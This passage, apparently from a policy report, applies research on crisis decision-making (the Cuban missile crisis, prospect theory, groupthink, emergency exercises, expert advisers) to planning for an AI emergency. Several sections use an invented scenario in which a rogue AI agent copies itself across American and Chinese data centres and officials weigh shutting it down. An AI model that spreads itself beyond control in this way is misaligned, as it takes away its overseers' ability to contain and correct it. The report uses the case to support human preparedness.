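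Rusk then divided the advisers into groups to work out each plan in detail. Lawyers explained that a blockade did not require a declaration of war, and that the Organization of American States could authorise it. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon suggested treating the blockade as a first step, with an attack to follow if the Soviets kept building. This appealed to some of those who had wanted to bomb at once. When Kennedy returned on Saturday 20 October, his advisers gave him four proposals:

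| First step | What would follow | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Air strike | Possibly an invasion | Maxwell Taylor, Bundy |
| Blockade | An ultimatum, then perhaps a strike within days | Robert Kennedy, Dillon, Llewellyn Thompson, John McCone |
| Blockade | A freeze on missile work, then a further decision | Rusk |
| Blockade | Negotiations, with American missiles abroad as part of the price | McNamara, Adlai Stevenson, apparently Theodore Sorensen |

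McNamara warned that bombing would destroy two-thirds of the missiles in Cuba at best. He also listed the drawbacks of his own plan, a blockade, which would be slow and cause political trouble at home, and might look weak. Kennedy chose the blockade and told the armed forces to be ready to strike the missiles by Monday or Tuesday, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council*.

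Kennedy chose the blockade partly because people who disagreed about the second step could agree on it as the first. He could still bomb Cuba later, whereas bombing first would have killed several thousand Russians and made it impossible to go back to a blockade. But the blockade did not stop work on the missile sites, and Kennedy expected about fifty missiles to be ready by mid-December if that work continued.

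In a television interview that December, published by the American Presidency Project, Kennedy said that if he and his advisers had had to act in the first 24 hours, they would probably not have chosen as prudently. Secrecy gave them more time. Analysts used it to photograph over 95 per cent of the island and found sites for missiles with twice the range of the first ones. Advisers could change their minds without newspapers accusing them of weakness. On the first day, McNamara had guessed that the secret would last about a week, and it lasted almost that long.

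But secrecy also kept out people who might have thought differently. On 22 October, hours before announcing the blockade, Kennedy received a message from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. Kennedy remarked that it contained the best argument for taking no action, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council*. By then he was looking for arguments to justify a decision he had already made.

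### The trade over Turkey

On the evening of Friday 26 October, Khrushchev privately offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Nearly all of Kennedy's advisers wanted to hold Khrushchev to the first offer. They feared that giving up an ally's missiles under threat would wreck NATO, and Bundy told the president that everyone in the government who dealt with the alliance agreed.

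Kennedy did not accept this. The Jupiters had little military value, and he thought most people would regard the exchange as "a very fair trade." He pointed out that the alternative was 500 bombing sorties in a week and possibly an invasion, "all because we wouldn't take missiles out of Turkey." General Taylor reported back to the Joint Chiefs that the president "seems to be the only one in favor of it," according to the U.S. Department of State's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*. The chiefs wanted to attack Cuba by Monday 29 October.

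That evening Kennedy took eight advisers into the Oval Office. Rusk suggested that Robert Kennedy tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove the Jupiters once the crisis was over, but that the offer would lapse if Moscow mentioned it. The group agreed quickly and kept the promise secret from the rest of ExComm, including Vice President Lyndon Johnson, McCone, Dillon and Taylor. Without telling the others in the room, Kennedy and Rusk also prepared a fallback in which the United Nations would publicly propose the same trade and Washington would accept. They never needed it, because Khrushchev agreed the next morning to withdraw his missiles.

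In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy tells this differently, crediting himself with the idea of ignoring Khrushchev's second message and accepting the first, a manoeuvre later nicknamed the "Trollope ploy". The historian Sheldon Stern, the first person outside ExComm to hear the tapes, calls this a myth in his History News Network article *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*. Robert Kennedy did press for a reply to the first offer, and the president agreed to try it, but the president repeatedly said that Khrushchev would raise Turkey again. The story helped to hide the real bargain. Within hours of the settlement, President Kennedy told former presidents Eisenhower, Truman and Hoover that he had not made a deal over Turkey.

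Stern's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, also for History News Network, corrects the memoir on other points. Robert Kennedy portrayed himself as a dove, and his biographer Arthur Schlesinger later quoted his warning on the first day that bombing would "kill an awful lot of people." On the tape, Kennedy says this while arguing that bombing was inadequate and that the United States should consider invading. That evening he wondered aloud about staging a pretext, to "sink the Maine again or something," referring to the American warship whose loss in Havana harbour helped start a war with Spain in 1898. He had political reasons to improve the story. When the White House aide Kenneth O'Donnell read a draft and said, "I thought your brother was president during the missile crisis," Kennedy reportedly answered, "He's not running, and I am." Sorensen helped put the book together, according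 to American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007).

Stern overstates some of his claims, though. He describes Robert Kennedy as a hawk throughout the crisis and denies that McNamara was the blockade's strongest advocate. But in the notes of 19 October, Robert Kennedy opposes a surprise attack and asks for action that leaves the Soviets a way out, and in the minutes of 20 October, McNamara makes the main case for the blockade. Stern relies mostly on the tapes, but President Kennedy did not tape Thursday night's meeting, Friday's discussions at the State Department or Saturday's decision. The recordings are therefore much better evidence about the missile trade than about how the president chose the blockade.

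### Removing options, then comparing the rest

According to poliheuristic theory, which the political scientist Alex Mintz began developing in the early 1990s, leaders narrow down their options in two stages. They first discard any option that would do them serious political harm, however good it is in other respects. Mintz calls this the "avoid-major-political-loss" principle in *Applied Decision Analysis*. They then compare the remaining options more carefully.

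*Key Concepts in the Poliheuristic Theory of Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Redd, 2023) compares two tests of the theory. In Redd's own experiment, participants handled an invented foreign-policy problem with the help of several advisers. Hearing from a political adviser made them more likely to reject an option for a single failing. The other test, by Özdamar and Erciyas, covers Turkey's decisions in three crises over Cyprus. In 1964 Prime Minister İnönü ruled out a full invasion and, when diplomacy failed, ordered limited air strikes. In 1967 Demirel ruled out doing nothing and chose diplomacy. In 1974 Ecevit ruled out both inaction and air strikes, and ordered an invasion.

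Özdamar and Erciyas count all three as support. But İnönü seems to have rejected invasion because of the trouble it would cause abroad, and Ecevit's first reasons for ruling out options were also diplomatic. If any strong objection counts as politically intolerable, the theory can explain almost any choice. Turkey also had better armed forces in 1974, which is a simpler reason for invading then and not before.

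The first stage fits the missile crisis well. On 16 October Kennedy thought his public warnings had ruled out doing nothing, and said ruefully, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." The first stage fits the missile trade less well, because a public trade would have been very damaging for him, yet he kept working on the idea until he found a way to do it secretly.

In an invented case, copies of a rogue AI agent are running in American data centres and a few Chinese ones. Officials have identified only some of the American sites. The president can shut down every data centre in the country, isolate the sites known to be infected, ask China to join in pooling records and disconnecting infected sites in both countries, or wait. Advisers score each option from 0 to 10.

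| Option | Stops the agent | Spares the economy | Political safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National shutdown | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Isolate selected sites | 4 | 7 | 7 | 18 |
| Approach China | 9 | 8 | 3 | 20 |
| Wait | 1 | 9 | 6 | 16 |

Suppose the president rejects any option that scores below 4 on the criterion being considered, and stops eliminating options when two are left. If the president considers politics first, he or she immediately eliminates the shutdown and the approach to China, even though one of them has the highest total score. The president then compares the totals for the remaining two options and chooses isolation, with 18, over waiting, with 16.

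If the president first asks which options would stop the agent, that test eliminates waiting. The economic test then eliminates the shutdown. Of the two remaining options, approaching China beats isolation by 20 to 18. The advisers' scores are the same in both cases, and only the order of the tests has changed.

The order matters because the president stops early. If every option had to pass all three tests, only isolation would survive, whatever the order. Dropping the China option isn't obviously a mistake, either. If political safety counted double, isolation would score 25 and China 23. A president might reasonably give it that much weight, since a leader who loses the support of Congress may be unable to carry out any plan for long.

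Before dropping an option, the president can ask whether another version of it would pass, which is a better safeguard than changing the order. If the score of 3 was for a public appeal to Beijing, a private approach, like Kennedy's promise about Turkey, might score 5 and stay on the list. The president could also isolate the known sites that night while diplomats contacted Beijing, but nobody would consider that combination if contacting China had already been ruled out.

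### Losses, analogies and experience

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their current situation. People feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they tend to gamble to avoid a loss but choose a certain gain over a gamble. In a 1981 experiment, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone. Given this description, 72 per cent chose the certain programme, but only 22 per cent did when the same programmes were described by how many people would die.

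Political scientists have used the theory to explain dangerous gambles such as President Carter's attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran, which he ordered as his position at home and abroad worsened. But the theory is hard to apply to Kennedy. He surely saw Soviet missiles in Cuba as a loss, and he accepted a great risk, since by one account he put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Yet he chose a less violent option than many of his advisers wanted, and he grew keener on a compromise as the danger increased. Supporters of the theory can reply that by 27 October the loss he feared most was a nuclear war. That may be true, but if researchers can pick the reference point afterwards, the theory is not much help in predicting a choice.

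"Isolation will save 60 of our 90 data centres" and "With isolation, we will lose 30 of our 90 data centres" describe the same plan, but the experiment suggests that the second wording may tempt a leader to choose a riskier option. An aide could present important options both ways.

Leaders also compare the present with past events when deciding what to do. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines President Johnson's decisions to escalate the war in Vietnam in 1965. Johnson and his advisers often compared Vietnam with Korea, where the United States had resisted a communist attack but had drawn China into the war by advancing too far north. The comparison suggested that they should fight and could succeed, but should avoid provoking China. Khong thinks this helps explain why Johnson sent troops and bombed gradually rather than withdrawing or bombing much harder. George Ball, the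 under secretary of state, instead compared the war with France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954, but persuaded few people.

A sceptic would say that leaders decide first and look for a suitable precedent later. Khong answers that officials made the same comparisons in private, where they had less need to impress anyone. The missile crisis partly supports both views. Marshall Carter of the CIA said on the first evening that a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor frightened him, and the comparison later became one of the main arguments against bombing without warning. In a 19 October meeting transcribed by Naftali and Zelikow, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, compared the blockade with the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. LeMay already wanted to bomb Cuba, so it seems unlikely that Munich had persuaded him.

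Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, in *Thinking in Time* (1986), advise officials to list how a precedent resembles and differs from the present situation before relying on it. One of their cases is the American swine flu scare of 1976, when an outbreak at an army base killed one soldier. Officials remembered the pandemic of 1918, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but no epidemic followed.

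In an AI emergency, somebody might propose shutting down all data centres, by analogy with the United States grounding all civilian aircraft on 11 September 2001. Both measures are fast, nationwide and intended to stop further attacks. But controllers knew where the aircraft were, while officials might not know where a rogue agent was running. Aircraft are also safe on the ground, whereas hospitals would need some of the data centres running to keep treating patients.

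Experience can help a leader resist advisers who are too sure of themselves. Elizabeth Saunders (2017) compared the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, when several advisers, including Dick Cheney and Colin Powell, served both presidents. She argues that George H. W. Bush, a former CIA director and vice president, could spot a weak plan, and that his advisers prepared more carefully because they knew it. His son had much less foreign-policy experience and was less able to check what his advisers told him. The advisers' long experience did not make up for this, and may have made them overconfident.

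These are only two cases, and the presidents also had different aims, so experience can't account for the whole difference. Still, the mechanism is believable. Kennedy had been through the Bay of Pigs, and at the first meeting in October he asked the photo analysts how they knew the object in the picture was a medium-range missile, as Stern recounts in *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)*. They said they could tell by its length, and he asked which part of the photograph showed it.

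Few heads of government could question an engineer about an AI model in the same way. A president with thirty years in foreign policy might question a general well but accept a weak technical claim without noticing that it is weak.

### Stress, deadlines and lack of sleep

Leaders can't draw a simple rule from experiments on stress. Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand (2016) combined 32 sets of results with 1,829 participants and found that stress made people take slightly more risks and make slightly worse decisions. The average effect was about a sixth of a standard deviation, and it appeared mainly in tasks where taking more risks was a bad idea.

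The findings conflict most over losses, which matter most in an emergency. Anthony Porcelli and Mauricio Delgado (2009) found that people under stress gambled more to avoid losses and less to make gains, so stress exaggerated the pattern prospect theory describes. Martin Kocher and colleagues (2013) found that time pressure made people more cautious about losses. Stress and deadlines usually come together in a real crisis, and nobody can say with confidence which effect would be stronger. Most participants in such studies are also betting small sums and have not spent a career getting used to pressure.

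Lack of sleep seems to do more specific harm. Yvonne Harrison and James Horne (1999) kept ten people awake for about 36 hours. The participants could still read and reason about a text, but did badly in a business game that required them to change plans as new information came in. The study is tiny, but leaders should take the result seriously, because a tired minister may sound sensible in a meeting while sticking to an outdated plan.

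Evidence from real crises is mixed as well. Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock (1977) found that leaders' messages expressed less complex thinking in crises that led to war, such as 1914, than in crises that ended peacefully, such as 1962. But leaders who have already decided on war may write more simply. In the historical tests of groupthink, short deadlines had little or no link with a poor decision process. Robert Kennedy claimed that some members of ExComm seemed to lose their judgement and stability under the pressure. Stern hears nothing on the tapes to support this and describes most of the discussion as calm and businesslike, although a microphone in the Cabinet Room could not record how members were coping at home at night.

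### Process, judgement and luck in 1962

Kennedy chose the blockade in large part because of good process. If he had acted on his first reaction, he would probably have bombed Cuba. McNamara's demand that consequences be written down, the working groups and several days of argument gave him a better option. Kennedy also let people disagree with him, sometimes quite rudely. On 18 October he asked the group which action would lessen the chance of a nuclear exchange, which he called "the final failure" (quoted by History News Network), and this kept the discussion on what mattered most.

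The trade involving the Turkish missiles was different, because nearly all of Kennedy's advisers opposed it when he heard them out at length on 27 October. If he had followed the majority, he might well have been at war by Tuesday. That is a reason to credit his own judgement, and he had been thinking about the Turkish missiles for some time. On 20 October he had said he would give them up at an appropriate time if the Soviets raised the subject, and the next day he was willing to consider a UN resolution removing missiles from Cuba, Turkey and Italy, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council*.

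Kennedy's judgement before the crisis looks less impressive. Bernstein points out in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that Kennedy was partly responsible for putting the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, and Stern thinks their activation was a key reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba. Bernstein also finds no document that settles what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused the private offer. The UN fallback suggests Kennedy would have accepted a public missile trade, but he also had an attack ready.

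Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had argued for an air strike, later attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck." He had a motive for saying so, since Kennedy had rejected his advice, but events on 27 October support him. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down the American U-2 without permission from Moscow. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. In the Atlantic, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Nobody in Washington knew about that argument, so neither Kennedy's judgement nor ExComm's discussions could have affected it.

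## Exercises, advisers and rules of discussion that improve decisions

Governments can prepare for an emergency meeting by rehearsing it, choosing technical experts in advance and setting rules for discussion that make it easier to disagree. Psychologists have tested some of these rules in experiments. Evidence that rehearsals lead to better decisions is harder to find.

### What exercises improve

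An exercise lets people practise a plan and discover where two of them think they have the same job. A former director of the White House Situation Room, writing for the consultancy Brunswick Group, describes a case in which the president asks to speak to a foreign leader and a military aide starts arranging the call, unaware that the national security adviser has already given the Situation Room the task. The former director saw such confusion in both exercises and real crises, so rehearsing evidently did not eliminate it.

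Exercises and training courses seem to improve people's knowledge and confidence. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, a review of earlier studies, describes an American course after which the average score on a 15-question test rose from about 72 to 94. In another study, 120 people rated their own skills at 2.2 out of 5 before training and 4.0 afterwards. The average was higher at a later follow-up, but only 59 of them replied, and those may have been the most enthusiastic.

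Performance in a real emergency is much harder to study, because few emergencies happen soon after an exercise. Manchester's health service, however, held two exercises shortly before a real attack. In March 2017, 108 people, mostly health service commanders, discussed an imagined disaster in a tabletop exercise called Elsa. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, hospital and ambulance staff practised in real time how to handle casualties from an imagined terrorist attack. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena.

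Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to the Manchester bombing. Those who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared by their training than those who had not, but they did not rate their own performance significantly higher. About nine in ten people in each group said they had been clear about their main role. Colleagues who had practised may have helped those who had not, which would hide some of the exercises' benefit.

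Of the 28 people who had attended Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 who had attended Elsa. This is slightly discouraging for ministers, whose exercises are usually discussions, like Elsa. However, the two exercises attracted people with different jobs, so the format may not explain the gap.

Skryabina and colleagues seem too generous in calling their evidence strong and objective, since it consists of self-reports and several of the researchers worked for Public Health England, which had helped with the exercises. The specific changes people described are more convincing. Staff had found and fixed a problem with blood supplies. One responder kept operating theatres free for head injuries because of something learned in the Socrates exercise. Managers used a new, unfinished plan for sharing casualties among hospitals because Socrates had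 given them confidence in it.

A minister who rehearses an AI emergency will therefore probably know the plan better and feel readier. Whether the minister will decide better is uncertain, and feeling ready could do harm if the plan is wrong. The benefit may also fade. One Manchester worker panicked for a couple of minutes before finding a card that listed what to do, and doubted that things would have gone so well six months after the exercise.

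### Three warnings from exercises

*Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, describes a week in July 2004 when more than 300 people from federal, state and local bodies planned for a fictional hurricane that flooded New Orleans. The scenario assumed 67,000 deaths and hundreds of thousands of people needing evacuation after the storm. The planners had already dropped the question of how to evacuate the city beforehand to save money. They then had to postpone a follow-up session planned for September because FEMA, the federal disaster agency, could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1 per cent of what it had committed to the project by August 2005.

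A session on transport finally took place in late July 2005. Participants worked out that they would need 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a storm arrived. They also reported that planning for buses and passengers was less than 10 per cent complete. No level of government arranged the buses. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, and Katrina struck two days later.

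Rescue crews did use one idea from the Hurricane Pam exercise, dropping people on the nearest dry ground and leaving others to move them on. They saved thousands, but many survivors then spent days without food or water because no transport came. State and local officials still argued that the exercise had reduced the damage, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). They were probably right, but the rescue plan was incomplete without buses.

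Britain had more time to act on Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal for an influenza pandemic in October 2016. The official report on it concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), a committee of ministers met in February 2017 and asked officials to consider keeping non-essential workers at home and taking more radical steps to slow a virus. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board drew up a work plan that left these ideas out. The ministers' committee never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal.

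By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still unfinished. *About Exercise Cygnus*, a statement by the health department (DHSC), says that the government accepted all 22 recommendations and that actions on all of them "have been taken forward". Both accounts can be true, since an action can be taken forward without being finished.

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he found the readiness board reassuring because it was "a resourced structure to make it happen." The board's existence may have made him less likely to ask what it had done. Even if the board had finished all its work, that would not have been enough for Covid-19. Participants in Cygnus had no chance to practise stopping a virus early on, and no British exercise had rehearsed mass testing or a lockdown.

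The American exercise Crimson Contagion came much closer to the pandemic, running in stages from January to August 2019 (City of Chicago, 2019). In the scenario, tourists spread a new influenza from China, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. A draft report described widespread confusion among federal officials, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Government Technology. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists problems with legal authority, funding and planning. HuffPost, also citing the Times, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons.

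Crimson Contagion is the weakest evidence of neglect among these cases. Its final report is dated January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first Covid-19 case. Officials had known about the main problems since August, but five months is not long to change a law or get money from Congress.

### From a finding to a change

Manchester's hospital staff fixed problems within two months because many of the people who found them could also fix them. Officials in the Hurricane Pam and Cygnus exercises mostly found problems that they needed someone else's money or authority to fix. To get such problems fixed, a government needs to name the person responsible, provide the money, set a deadline and test the repair.

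After the Cygnus exercise, two departments shared the chair of the readiness board, and two ministers were supposed to report on its progress. In August 2017 the head of the government's emergency planning staff warned that the health department had not committed enough resources. The board was due to finish in early 2018, but ministers postponed their next update to early 2019. A deadline has little effect unless someone outside the project is waiting for the result. Repeated exercises also do little by themselves, since those Britain held from 2003 to 2016 kept exposing the same weaknesses.

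During Cygnus, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country to save more lives overall. He refused, and officials then wrote new procedures for making such decisions, the clearest improvement made after the exercise. A prime minister might similarly refuse to disconnect a data centre that hospitals need. Officials should find that out in an exercise, which they can do only if the prime minister sometimes takes part in person.

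The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, a public report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and an action plan within six months that sets out who would do what. *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reports that the government aimed to publish its findings within three months but said that a report might take up to twelve. Twelve months would be far too slow for AI, because developers may have replaced the models in the exercise by then.

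If an exercise shows that nobody on duty at night can interpret a developer's records, a useful response would, for example, name the official responsible, give them £300,000 for a night rota and set a deadline of 1 March, rather than just recommend that the government "improve technical capability". Someone would then test the new arrangement one night in April by giving the duty officer an unfamiliar set of records at 2 a.m. This advice comes mainly from cases in which several of these measures were missing at once, so it's hard to say which matters most.

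### Janis's remedies and multiple advocacy

Irving Janis proposed several ways to prevent groupthink. Leaders should keep their preferences to themselves at the start and ask every member to voice doubts. Separate groups should work on the same problem under different chairs. Members should talk to trusted colleagues in their own departments, and outside experts should attend meetings and challenge the group. At least one member should be assigned to argue against the favoured option as devil's advocate. Once the group has agreed, it should hold a "second-chance" meeting where members can raise remaining doubts before the decision is final.

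Among the remedies for groupthink, the advice that leaders should keep quiet about their preferences has the best support from tests of the theory. Janis drew most of the others from his reading of cases such as the Cuban missile crisis. In an AI emergency, consulting colleagues might also leak secrets, and a second meeting to reconsider the decision might come too late.

Janis wanted to keep groups from agreeing too easily. In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George addressed a different problem, that advisers often disagree but compete on unequal terms. He proposed multiple advocacy, an organised debate in front of the leader. The advocates need roughly equal information, expert staff, influence and skill in argument. The method also requires enough time for a proper exchange and a leader who is willing to listen.

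George wanted a neutral manager, normally the national security adviser, to keep the debate among advisers fair by helping the weaker side, finding an advocate for any option that nobody is defending, and arranging independent checks on doubtful facts. If a developer brought ten engineers and the only sceptic was one official from a government testing office, the manager might assign two engineers to help the official and make sure they saw the same data as the developer's team.

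George thought the manager should not also promote a policy, because the other advisers would stop trusting the process. American presidents often ignore this. McGeorge Bundy argued for an air strike in October 1962, and in 2025 Marco Rubio ran both the NSC and the State Department. An official who has to present the State Department's case can hardly ensure that its rivals get a fair hearing.

The evidence for multiple advocacy comes from cases. Roger Porter concluded that it had worked well on President Ford's Economic Policy Board, although he was judging a process he had helped run. In 1953 President Eisenhower gave three teams several weeks to develop rival policies towards the Soviet Union, in an exercise called Project Solarium. No experiment has tested the full method on a government in a crisis. Officials who must decide by midnight can use only a reduced version.

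### Devil's advocates and genuine dissenters

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) had groups of business students discuss a business problem in one of three ways. Some groups looked for a consensus. In others, some members played devil's advocate and criticised the others' recommendation. The rest used "dialectical inquiry," in which one side answers the other's plan with a plan based on opposite assumptions. Both kinds of structured conflict led to better recommendations than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy.

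However, members of the consensus groups were happier, accepted the decision more fully and were keener to work together again. The lower acceptance in the other groups is a drawback for a government, because advisers who lose an argument may have to carry out the decision an hour later.

In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published experiments comparing devil's advocates with people who actually held a minority view. Genuine dissenters prompted more original thinking. Devil's advocates tended to make listeners think of further reasons for what they already believed, perhaps because the listeners knew that the critic was playing a part and did not need persuading.

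These results are compatible. Schweiger and colleagues compared structured criticism with an ordinary search for consensus and scored the recommendations. Nemeth and colleagues compared two kinds of critic and mainly measured how people thought, not how well they decided. Together, the studies suggest that having a devil's advocate is better than having no critic, but that a chair should first look for someone who really disagrees.

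A doubter can help a group even when the doubter is wrong. In an experiment with managers, published in 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that genuine disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their first choice. In 2006 they found that disagreement helped groups solve hidden profiles, problems in which the members hold different clues, even when nobody began with the right answer.

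Governments can also ask outsiders to criticise their plans. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends "red teams" that mix specialists with people who know little about the subject but are good at spotting weak reasoning. It bases this recommendation mainly on support from many witnesses. Red teams seem better suited to criticising plans and exercises in advance than to joining an emergency meeting, where the members would first need a full briefing.

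### Choosing the experts beforehand

A government that starts looking for an AI specialist during an emergency will probably call whoever its officials already know. Britain partly addresses this with a register of experts for the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gives COBR scientific advice. The UK Government (2026) has promised to improve the selection process during 2026 and to update the experts' terms of service by 2027. It also warns that a register cannot cover every possible emergency and must stay small enough to use in a crisis.

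For AI, such a register would need to cover several distinct skills. Someone who studies how models form goals may know little about tracing an intruder through a network, and experts in either field may not know how to shut down a data centre without damaging it. The register should name two or three people for each skill, because one may be on a flight and another may work for the company concerned.

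Experts also need security clearance. The Institute for Government notes that Britain classified the minutes of SAGE's meetings on the 2018 Salisbury chemical attack. An AI emergency might involve intelligence about foreign hackers, and vetting someone to see the most secret material usually takes months. Experts may be able to get emergency access to a few documents, but if they see only part of the evidence, they might draw the wrong conclusion.

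Advisers' employers also have to release them. During the pandemic, the UK government paid some universities to cover the teaching duties of scientists working for SAGE, according to the Government Office for Science's *List of participants of SAGE and related sub-groups*. A small AI safety group might lose half its technical staff for a month and need similar help.

It also helps if leaders have already met the experts. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that everyone wants scientific advice in an emergency, but that between emergencies "you have to kind of elbow your way in." In a quiet month, an engineer could spend an hour explaining to the prime minister what a shutdown can and cannot do. The prime minister could ask basic questions without embarrassment, and the engineer might find it easier to interrupt during an emergency. No experiment has tested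 such introductions, but they take little time.

Officials disagree about how much of the experts' disagreement a leader should hear. Whitty thought asking ministers to choose between competing scientific views "in the heat of an emergency" would be unhelpful. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, wanted politicians to say "tell me about the debate," and the Inquiry agreed, at least for decisions made in advance. Whitty has a point, because a minister can't settle a technical dispute by picking the scientist whose manner they prefer. But a minister who hears only the agreed view can't judge how risky it is to rely on it. A chair could ask for the leading view, the strongest alternative and the test that would decide between them.

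### Experts who work for developers

In an AI emergency, the people who understand the model best may own shares in the company that made it. Leaders would lack basic facts without these experts, but letting them recommend what to do would give them influence over a decision that might cost them a lot of money.

Britain's experience with Covid-19 suggests dealing with advisers' conflicts of interest before an emergency. *BMJ*'s *Conflicts of interest among the UK government’s covid-19 advisers*, from 2020, reported that the government was publishing SAGE's advice but not its members' financial interests. The FSA, Britain's food safety regulator, has conflict-of-interest rules that cover both its register of specialists and outside experts who advise it only occasionally. AI experts could likewise declare their shares, consulting fees and job offers when they join a register, and update the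 list every few months, since this would be hard to do carefully during an emergency.

The developer's engineers should have a narrower role than other experts, because declaring a conflict of interest does not remove it. They can explain what the records show, what they have not checked and how a shutdown would work. Another specialist should read the same records. The engineers can leave before the leader decides, but stay within reach in case the decision turns out to be technically impossible.

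A rival company's engineer is an imperfect replacement because that company might profit from the shutdown. Government testers have fewer financial ties but may know less about the particular model, and some may hope to work for its developer later. A chair who knows about these interests can at least notice when advisers with opposite interests agree, which is better evidence that their advice is sound than agreement among colleagues.

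### The first two hours

The sample agenda below assumes a leader has two hours before making a first decision. Nobody has tested the whole sequence. The label "Experiments" means that laboratory studies support a step's main idea, though most of these studies used students who faced no emergency.

| Minutes | What happens | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The chair asks how fast the harm is growing, and the leader approves any urgent step that officials can easily reverse | Judgment |
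| 5–10 | Everyone privately writes down a preferred option, a doubt and any fact that others may lack; the leader states no preference | Experiments |
| 10–35 | Engineers and analysts give their conclusions, the evidence for them and where it came from | Cases |
| 35–45 | The chair reads out facts that only one person wrote down | Experiments |
| 45–70 | Two teams with similar staff and the same data develop rival options while the leader is out of the room | Cases |
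| 70–90 | Each team criticises the other's option; genuine doubters speak first, and the chair appoints a devil's advocate if there are none | Experiments |
| 90–100 | The leader speaks privately to advisers who may be holding back | Cases |
| 100–115 | The leader chooses, and officials repeat the order and the fallback in their own words | Cases |
| 115–120 | The chair records objections and sets a time to review the decision | Judgment |

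The chair should keep the written preferences private until the group has heard the facts. Andreas Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who began by learning one another's preferences paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions. The notes also let a quiet engineer mention a clue without interrupting a cabinet minister.

Several of the steps supported by cases respond to failures in earlier crises, such as the misunderstanding over the fallback plan at the Bay of Pigs. These steps may well address those failures, but there is no way to test whether they would have prevented them.

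Whether there is time for a two-hour argument depends on how fast the damage is growing. If it doubles every three days, it grows by about 2 per cent during the meeting. If it doubles every half hour, it grows sixteenfold, and the leader should take the urgent step at once and hold the argument afterwards. With only 20 minutes, the chair could keep the written notes, one round of objections and the repetition of the order, though choosing these three is also a matter of judgment.

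An agenda can't make a leader take an objection seriously. During the Vietnam War, George Ball sincerely argued against escalation inside President Johnson's government. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the White House and the State Department, wrote in 1968 that Ball's colleagues had turned him into the official devil's advocate on Vietnam. This allowed Ball to feel that he had done his duty and his colleagues to feel that they had listened, while the war continued.

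Leaders are sometimes right to overrule their advisers, as Kennedy was about the missiles in Turkey. But a leader who has already decided can use a well-run debate to make the decision look open. Before giving the order, the leader could answer the strongest objection aloud and say what would make them reverse the decision. A leader determined to ignore the objection could answer badly or refuse, but the record would at least show that they had heard it.

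## Triggers, plans, legal powers and contacts agreed in advance

A leader's good decision can achieve nothing if the order never reaches the people who must carry it out, or if nobody has the legal power to act on it. In 2001 an American order to shoot down hijacked airliners did not reach the pilots. In 2008 American officials said the law did not let them rescue a bank.

### Orders that go nowhere

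On 11 September 2001, after hijackers had crashed airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, officials believed another hijacked plane, United 93, was heading for Washington. Between 10:10 and 10:15 a.m., Vice President Dick Cheney, in a shelter under the White House, told a military aide that fighters had permission to shoot it down. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, the plane had already crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03.

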